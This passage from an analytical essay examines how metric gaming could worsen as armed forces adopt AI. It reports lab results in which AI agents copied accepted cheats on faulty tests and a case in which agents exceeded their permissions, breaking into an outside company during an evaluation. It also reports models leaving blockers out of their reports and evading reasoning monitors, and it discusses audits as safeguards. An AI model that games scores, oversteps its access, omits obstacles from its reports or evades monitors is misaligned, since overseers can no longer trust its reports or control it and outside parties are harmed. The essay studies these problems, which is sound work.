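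Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. An accepted cheat may both give permission to cheat and show how to pass. Rejecting it would remove the permission but leave the example in the record. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent.

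Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the system had accepted the earlier cheat, compared with 82 percent when the record showed that it had.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

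Cheating did not always carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, respectively. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

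Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of work.

### Fewer improper actions, more omissions

In a case of reward hacking in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into a company outside the test, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main aim appeared to be learning how the scoring worked.

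OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a hard or impossible task. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. These large improvements came soon after the models that Vaid mostly tested.

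OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section titled "Blocker Deception".

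A supervisor may find an omission harder to catch than an improper action. Suppose an agent has to check the maintenance records of 40 trucks for overdue repairs. It cannot open five of the files, and it reports that it found nothing overdue. The report is accurate for the 35 trucks it checked, but an officer who doesn't know about the five files will think all 40 are in order. The activity log will show no forbidden action.

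The tests may also be getting less reliable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects the tests to become more misleading over time and argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone cannot settle this, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could score the same as one that behaves well everywhere.

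### A thought experiment and a dogfight

The best-known military story about reward hacking describes events that did not happen. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI test and operations for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defense missile sites. A human operator could veto its strikes. In the story, the drone killed the operator because the vetoes kept it from earning points. After trainers penalized it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the vetoes.

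Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation, so it is not evidence of how any drone has behaved.

The thought experiment also assumes that the drone can identify the operator as the source of the vetoes and can fire without the operator's permission. If its weapons worked only after the operator approved a strike, it could not shoot the operator, and destroying the tower would leave it unable to fire at all. The story still illustrates an incomplete score, since the drone gets points for destroying sites and none for obeying a veto.

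In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight trials, in which AI programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another using only guns. The winner, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five to nothing. It won with head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid human pilots to make because the two aircraft could collide.

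This is not a clear case of reward hacking, because those rules protect pilots during practice, and a pilot in a real war might accept more risk. But nobody dies in a simulated collision, so the program had no reason to avoid a tactic that people had ruled out for safety. If each head-on pass carried a hypothetical 2 percent chance of collision, a pilot who made 50 passes would have a 64 percent chance of at least one collision. A record of simulated victories does not measure that danger. The AI also had exact information about its opponent's position, which a pilot in combat seldom has.

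### From the laboratory to armed forces

No public evidence shows an AI system optimizing a real military metric without a human in between, so applying these results to armed forces requires an inference. The strength of that inference varies by result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to anything that fits its assumptions, including an army. But armies can revise their metrics, as Ukraine has done several times with its points. The shape of Gao and colleagues' curves may carry over to armies, but their numbers come from language models answering questions and do not show how many sorties or targets would be too many.

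The agent experiments are more directly relevant because armed forces use some of the same general-purpose models. For example, the Maven targeting system used Claude during the war with Iran. An agent that compiled readiness reports would have access to records and information about which numbers its superiors wanted, much like the agents in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

The rate of cheating would depend heavily on how often an honest agent could not reach its target. Roughly,

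false reports = reports × share with an unreachable target × chance of cheating on those

Suppose agents write 1,000 reports a month and, when they cannot honestly reach the target, cheat 31 percent of the time, the average rate in the benchmark. If 2 percent of the targets are unreachable, the agents will write about six false reports a month. If half are unreachable, they will write 155. The share of unreachable targets could be high in an army, as the US Army's impossible training requirements showed.

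A human officer would normally sign the report. He might catch the cheating, or he might welcome the number and not look closely. None of these experiments included a human supervisor whose promotion depended on the agent's score.

Vaid's results would matter most if many agents could read one another's work. Secrecy rules often keep military networks separate, which would make it harder for a method of cheating to spread between units. It could still spread within a headquarters where agents shared a record.

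The researchers in these experiments also knew which test was faulty and which 30 patients qualified, so they could tell whether an agent had cheated. But a military program could raise its score without cheating and still do little for the purpose of the war. For example, a scheduling program could maximize sorties but miss the enemy's convoys at dusk, without breaking any rules or falsifying any records. Neither Li and colleagues' judges nor Vaid's test for cheating would count that as a failure.

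## Whether AI would widen the gap, and what could limit it

Officers chased body counts, sorties and readiness grades long before they had AI, so anyone who expects AI to make the problem worse has to explain what it adds. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a general explanation in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argues that goals people can measure over a short period are already easier to pursue than other goals, and that machine learning will widen the difference by trying a huge number of strategies. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many arguments and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly see whether he chose well.

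Armies have both kinds of goal. A program could compare a thousand patrol schedules by the number of attacks in the following week, but not by whether an allied government survives after foreign troops leave, because that happens only once, years later. Christiano offers an argument rather than data, however, and his essay is about society as a whole. Whether his argument holds for armed forces depends on several more specific claims.

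### How AI could make the problem worse

AI speeds up military action much more than it speeds up the evidence about whether the action is working. Suppose a cabinet reviews a war every 30 days. A force that strikes 10 targets a day will hit 300 between reviews. At 340 a day, roughly the American average in Iran, it will hit 10,200. If the force has been hitting the wrong things, then

harm before correction = harm per strike × strikes per day × days until someone corrects it

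Faster software raises the number of strikes per day but does little to shorten the wait to see whether they worked, which depends on how the enemy's leaders react. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that nobody can know in advance whether a plan written by AI will work. People may still disagree afterward about whether the plan was good, because a plan that failed may have been the best one available.

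A program can also search more widely than a staff can. Suppose a score equals true quality plus random error, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-scoring of 10 plans will score about 22 points above average, and its true quality will be about 11 points above average. For the best-scoring of 1,000 plans, those figures are about 46 and 23. The score overstates the second plan by about twice as much, but that plan is also about twice as far above average in true quality. A wider search can therefore lead to a better plan even as it widens the gap between score and true quality. It does harm when it finds plans that score well because of flaws in the metric.

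Such plans are easy to find in personnel data. In *The Evil Genie*, US Air Force major Joseph Hoecherl points out that headquarters can raise a unit's personnel rating by cutting the number of positions it is authorized to fill. A unit with 80 people and 100 positions rises from 80 percent to 91 percent if headquarters cuts the positions to 88, though it has gained no one. Hoecherl saw highly educated members of a group assigned to improve readiness recommend blocking any growth in authorized positions at the units concerned so that their ratings could recover. A program told to raise the rating could find the same trick in every unit at once.

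Shared software can spread an honest mistake just as widely. If the staffs of 100 battalions each have a 5 percent chance of misreading a new kind of enemy vehicle, and they err independently, about five battalions will get it wrong and the others can cover for them. If all 100 use one program with the same 5 percent chance of error, the average is still five, but there is a 95 percent chance that none will be wrong and a 5 percent chance that all will. Christiano worries that many automated systems could fail together during a crisis such as a war, when conditions differ most from those in their training data. A shared program is also easier to correct, because engineers can fix it once instead of correcting 100 staffs separately.

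The danger grows if the same software chooses an action and reports the result. Suppose a program mistakes a shed for a rocket launcher in 10 percent of cases. An independent reviewer who catches four-fifths of these mistakes reduces the error rate to 2 percent. But if the program reviews its own strikes and repeats its mistakes, the error rate stays at 10 percent, and each wrecked shed is reported as a destroyed launcher. American pilots in Laos also reported on their own strikes, but the CIA had separate estimates of how many trucks North Vietnam owned. If every agency used the same program to interpret its images, there might be no separate estimate.

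Finally, automation may leave fewer people in a position to object. Hoecherl notes that people tend to accept the default but can reject it and raise a problem, and that there will now be "fewer human eyes" on whether a metric is adequate. If one officer in 100 would challenge a bad metric, a staff of 2,000 would include about 20 such officers, while a staff of 20 would have only an 18 percent chance of including any. Promotion can reduce the odds further, since Hoecherl argues that officers who do best under a flawed metric tend to become the senior leaders and are the least likely to challenge it.

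Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. AI that replaced that work would weaken the second protection, and it might also pursue a system's existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. The paper mainly discusses economies, cultures and states, but the reasoning extends to armies. A government that needs soldiers has to keep them willing to fight. American soldiers in Vietnam sometimes refused orders, and many Afghan soldiers surrendered in 2021. A force of machines could keep raising its score after human soldiers would have given up. That would also help a country with a good cause and exhausted troops, so the lost protection has to be weighed against the lives machines might save.

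*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Armed forces have adopted AI unevenly. Special operators in Somalia, for example, reportedly disconnected Maven. But AI has improved greatly since then, and commanders have less reason to turn off a tool they find useful.

### Whether countable results favor attack

A strike happens at a particular time and place, and is usually captured on video. Restraint often succeeds by preventing events such as ambushes, which leaves nothing to film. An analyst could count prevented ambushes only by estimating how many would otherwise have happened. A staff that needs a number by evening will therefore find it much easier to credit a strike than a week of guarding a road or talking to village elders.

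A commander might suspect that ten guerrillas are living in a village. A raid this week would kill four of them on average, while talks with the elders would have an even chance of ending attacks from the village for a year. Under a casualty count, the raid scores 4 and the talks score 0, even if they end the attacks. A program trained on past operations would be further biased toward the raid, because its training data would contain many more measured results of raids than of talks.

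The choice of data can exclude restraint before anyone sets a score. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, a critique for the Carnegie Endowment, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue that Western targeting represents the enemy as a system of possible targets and leaves out why the enemy fights. Software built around that picture can recommend which bridge to hit next but not an offer that would make the enemy stop. The United States tried to collect such knowledge in Iraq and Afghanistan by sending Human Terrain Teams to study local culture, but Barrett-Taylor and Wilde write that commands arguably set the teams' work aside as surveillance and targeting took the lead in the wars.

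They also distinguish efficiency (saving time and labor) from efficacy (achieving the purpose of the war), and think militaries have made efficiency an end in itself. Guided weapons made up 8 percent of American munitions in the 1991 Gulf War and 68 percent in Iraq in 2003. Yet the 2003 precision strikes aimed at senior Iraqi leaders failed to kill them and killed more than 100 civilians. This is weaker evidence against precision weapons than it looks, because the invasion still overthrew Iraq's government within weeks, although guided weapons could not settle who would govern afterward.

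A unit can improve some countable results, such as readiness ratings and district control, without attacking. Ukraine awards ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one, and the 18th Airborne Corps counted good decisions to reject a target along with good decisions to strike. So a headquarters can reward restraint when it produces an event, such as a prisoner or a canceled strike. Rewarding a quiet month is much harder, because the commander may have caused the quiet or merely been lucky.

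### How AI could narrow the gap

AI could also make it easier to include what a simple count omits. In the earlier example of a force dividing 10 units of effort between combat and protecting civilians, a score that ignored protection led to a 29 percent loss of value. Suppose headquarters adds a measure of protection but gives it only half the weight it deserves:

score = √combat + ½ × √protection

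A program maximizing this score puts 8 units into combat and 2 into protection, which reduces the loss to 5 percent. Manheim (2020) similarly argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that even a crude measure of a neglected goal can help a lot, because leaving the goal out gives it a weight of zero. MACV had more than 180 metrics and no good way to combine them, but a program could easily track them all.

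Adding more indicators does not help if people can cheat on all of them in the same way. Manheim gives the example of a school that responds to cheating on tests by adding tests in more subjects. Combining indicators also requires someone to choose their weights. Schroden (2011), in *Why Operations Assessments Fail*, criticized a US Army manual for averaging numbers with different units and subjective weights, as if all the actions in a war were independent of one another. A computer can calculate such an average faster, but the result is no more meaningful.

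Checking reports against other evidence is a more promising use of AI. The CIA compared claims of destroyed trucks with import estimates and photographs of truck parks over several years. A program could do this for every claim and flag a contradiction the same day. It could also compare a battalion's readiness report with its orders for spare parts. These checks need sources that the reporting unit does not control.

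AI could also help identify causes. During the Vietnam War, a simple regression could have revealed the harm from bombing that Dell and Querubin found decades later. A program could rerun such an analysis every month and recommend changing the weights before a bad policy had lasted a year. But where the air force bombed every hamlet of a certain kind, even a very capable program would have no similar unbombed hamlets for comparison.

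An AI program also has no career to protect, which removes one of the strongest causes of false reports in Vietnam and Afghanistan. It does not need an impressive result before a six-month command ends, and it will not lose a promotion for reporting that a battalion is unready. The incentive to raise a score remains, and AI agents in laboratory tests have altered records to reach a target. But some models never did so in those tests, which suggests that developers can train a model to report more reliably than an officer worried about promotion.

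The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay go further and argue that AI will make people more important in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, separate prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which decides what outcomes are worth. When one good becomes cheaper, demand rises for the goods people use with it, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Cheap predictions should therefore increase the need for judgment. They expect the balance between people and machines to vary by task:

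| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as with mistakes in targeting |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

*Goodhart's Law*, an article by the security researcher Zac Rogers in Grounded Curiosity, makes a similar distinction. An engineer can rate the wear on a brake pad from 1 to 5 and lose little information, but the same scale badly misrepresents a population's loyalty or fear.

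A proxy metric can make a task seem to require less judgment than it does. Deciding how to defeat an insurgency takes difficult judgment, but a government that asks only for more enemy dead makes the goal look clear. It may then automate the work with little reliable data. Goldfarb and Lindsay consider this combination of an apparently clear goal and poor data risky.

They argue on economic grounds that armies will need more judgment, but an army that needs more judgment can still cut the staff who supply it. They also acknowledge that when leaders can specify their judgment in advance, decisions may become concentrated at the top, with machines applying one choice in many situations. AI has taken on much more planning and analysis since 2020, so the line between prediction and judgment has probably moved, though deciding what a war is for remains a political choice however capable the software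 becomes.

Goldfarb and Lindsay add that a clever enemy will change the problem once AI becomes good at solving it, for example by planting false data or presenting targets that are morally harder to strike. They expect this to make wars longer and less decisive. A force's scores could then improve on the old problem even though the enemy has changed how it fights.

AI seems likely to narrow the gap where the real result is known quickly, such as whether a repaired truck starts. It seems likely to widen the gap in targeting and attrition, where the score arrives within hours but the political result may take years.

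### Keeping the numbers honest

Headquarters can try to keep the measures it learns from separate from those it uses to reward people. People have little reason to inflate a number if they gain nothing from a high one. Manheim describes a reading test for young children in Britain that was useful for finding those at risk of falling behind. After the government began using it to hold schools accountable, it added almost nothing to teachers' existing assessments. The early hamlet grades in Vietnam, which staff said they did not use to judge advisers, showed little sign of deliberate inflation. These cases suggest that separation helps, but they don't prove it, and the separation is hard to maintain because generals will want to use accurate numbers to decide promotions.

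Headquarters can also keep the measure secret, so that people pursue the goal as they understand it. Manheim warns that a secret measure becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded, and that the people being judged may learn the details from those who run the system. Headquarters can instead publish ten possible measures and draw three at random after the month ends. Either approach can seem unfair to the units being graded. A measure may also be harder to keep secret from AI agents, which can run many trials to infer what earns a reward. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did so mainly to learn how a test was scored.

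Random audits work even when everyone knows the measure. If 5 percent of a thousand reports are false, checking 20 at random gives a 64 percent chance of finding at least one false report, and checking 60 gives about 95 percent. Auditors have to check the reports physically, by counting soldiers on parade or ordering trucks out of the gate, rather than against other paperwork. They also have to repeat the audits, because conditions change. Israel checked a sample of Lavender's output early on and treated the result as a reason to check less, but that result no longer applied once officers lowered the threshold.

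A different problem is that people can pursue a score too hard. Manheim suggests using a metric as a minimum standard, so that a unit gains nothing by exceeding it. The experiments with language models support limiting the pressure, since moderate selection improved the models' answers and heavy selection made them worse. But people may treat a limit as a target. When regulators capped the hours airline crews could work, airlines began to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and Manheim says some crews may now be more overworked than before. A readiness cutoff similarly encourages units to move just enough soldiers to reach it.

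A headquarters could limit a scheduling program's search by letting it choose freely among plans similar to those already tried and sending anything far outside that range to an officer. This would prevent some extreme plans but also miss some good ones. Nobody has published a test of such a limit in an armed force.

### Looking beyond the numbers

Outside assessors can examine problems that a command would rather ignore. SIGAR, GAO and the CIA all exposed weaknesses in the ratings or counts they examined, and their staff did not depend on the forces they were judging for promotion or pay. Outside assessment is probably the best-supported safeguard in the historical record, at least for finding errors. It is much less effective at getting them corrected, since SIGAR published its findings 11 years before the Afghan forces collapsed.

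Analysts who worked on Afghanistan disagreed about who could repair the military's own assessments. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken*, called the process untrustworthy but thought regional commanders had the authority to fix it. Schroden, who spent five years working on assessments for Iraq, Afghanistan and several commands, thought fixing it would take a senior advocate in the Pentagon. He described a "failure cycle" in which confusing doctrine leads to poor training, which leads to poor assessments, so commanders lose interest and nobody pushes to improve the doctrine. He recommended that the military stop all such assessments until it broke the cycle, because many did as much harm as good.

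Schroden also wanted written narratives to replace charts of red, yellow and green circles. If a province goes from red to yellow because attacks fell, a narrative can explain that the insurgents won and no longer needed to attack. In *Embracing the Fog of War*, a study for the research organization RAND, Connable (2012) likewise blamed overreliance on aggregated numbers and proposed "contextual assessment" as an alternative to the centralized, quantitative approach. The case for narratives is based mainly on experience and reasoning, and officers can make their written assessments as optimistic as their numerical ones.

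AI weakens one of the main arguments for narratives. Schroden valued them partly because writing one forces an assessor to think the problem through. A language model can produce ten pages of fluent explanation from the same unreliable table, and a general reading it may not know whether anyone thought about the province. To check this, a command could require the officer who signs the narrative to defend it in person, without notes.

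Checks after a strike can expose unchallenged assumptions, which Larry Lewis, the former civilian harm adviser, blames for many civilian deaths. Before a strike, the staff could record who it expects to find and how the strike should help. Afterward, separate investigators could establish who died, and analysts could assess whether the strike helped as expected. Checking the benefit matters as much as identifying the dead, because a bomb can kill the intended guerrilla and bring his brothers into the insurgency. These checks require access to the strike site, which investigators often lack, and records of when the staff used AI, which US Central Command apparently did not have for its 2024 strikes in Iraq.

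Political leaders could also hold reviews after a set number of actions rather than on set dates. A review after every 1,000 strikes would come about every three months at 11 strikes a day, and every three days at 340. Ministers could not hold a serious review every three days, so they would have to slow the strikes or let officials conduct most of the reviews. In each review, the reviewers could apply what Hoecherl calls the evil genie test and imagine a bad outcome that would still produce good scores. In Iran, officials could have imagined hitting 13,000 targets while the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively closed.

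### When the strategy is wrong

Secrecy, random measures and audits cannot correct a wrong strategy. They can make a count more accurate, but an accurate body count would not have stopped Hanoi from sending more men. Separating rewards from the count would have given battalions less reason to neglect villages, though a general who believed in attrition could still have ordered them into the jungle. Limiting the pursuit of a score reduces the harm a bad strategy does without showing that the strategy is bad.

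Outside assessments, honest narratives and checks on whether strikes helped can reveal the gap if the people doing them are allowed to question the strategy. An inspector ordered to verify truck kills will check only whether the trucks were destroyed, not whether destroying them helped. Even a clear warning has no effect unless someone with authority acts on it. McNamara gave Johnson a pessimistic report in October 1966, but American troops stayed in Vietnam for another six years.

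Leaders might find such a warning harder to dismiss if they had written down beforehand what would count as failure. The Honolulu goals came close to this by giving Westmoreland until the end of 1966 to inflict losses as fast as the enemy replaced them. The deadline passed, and in April 1967 he asked for more troops.
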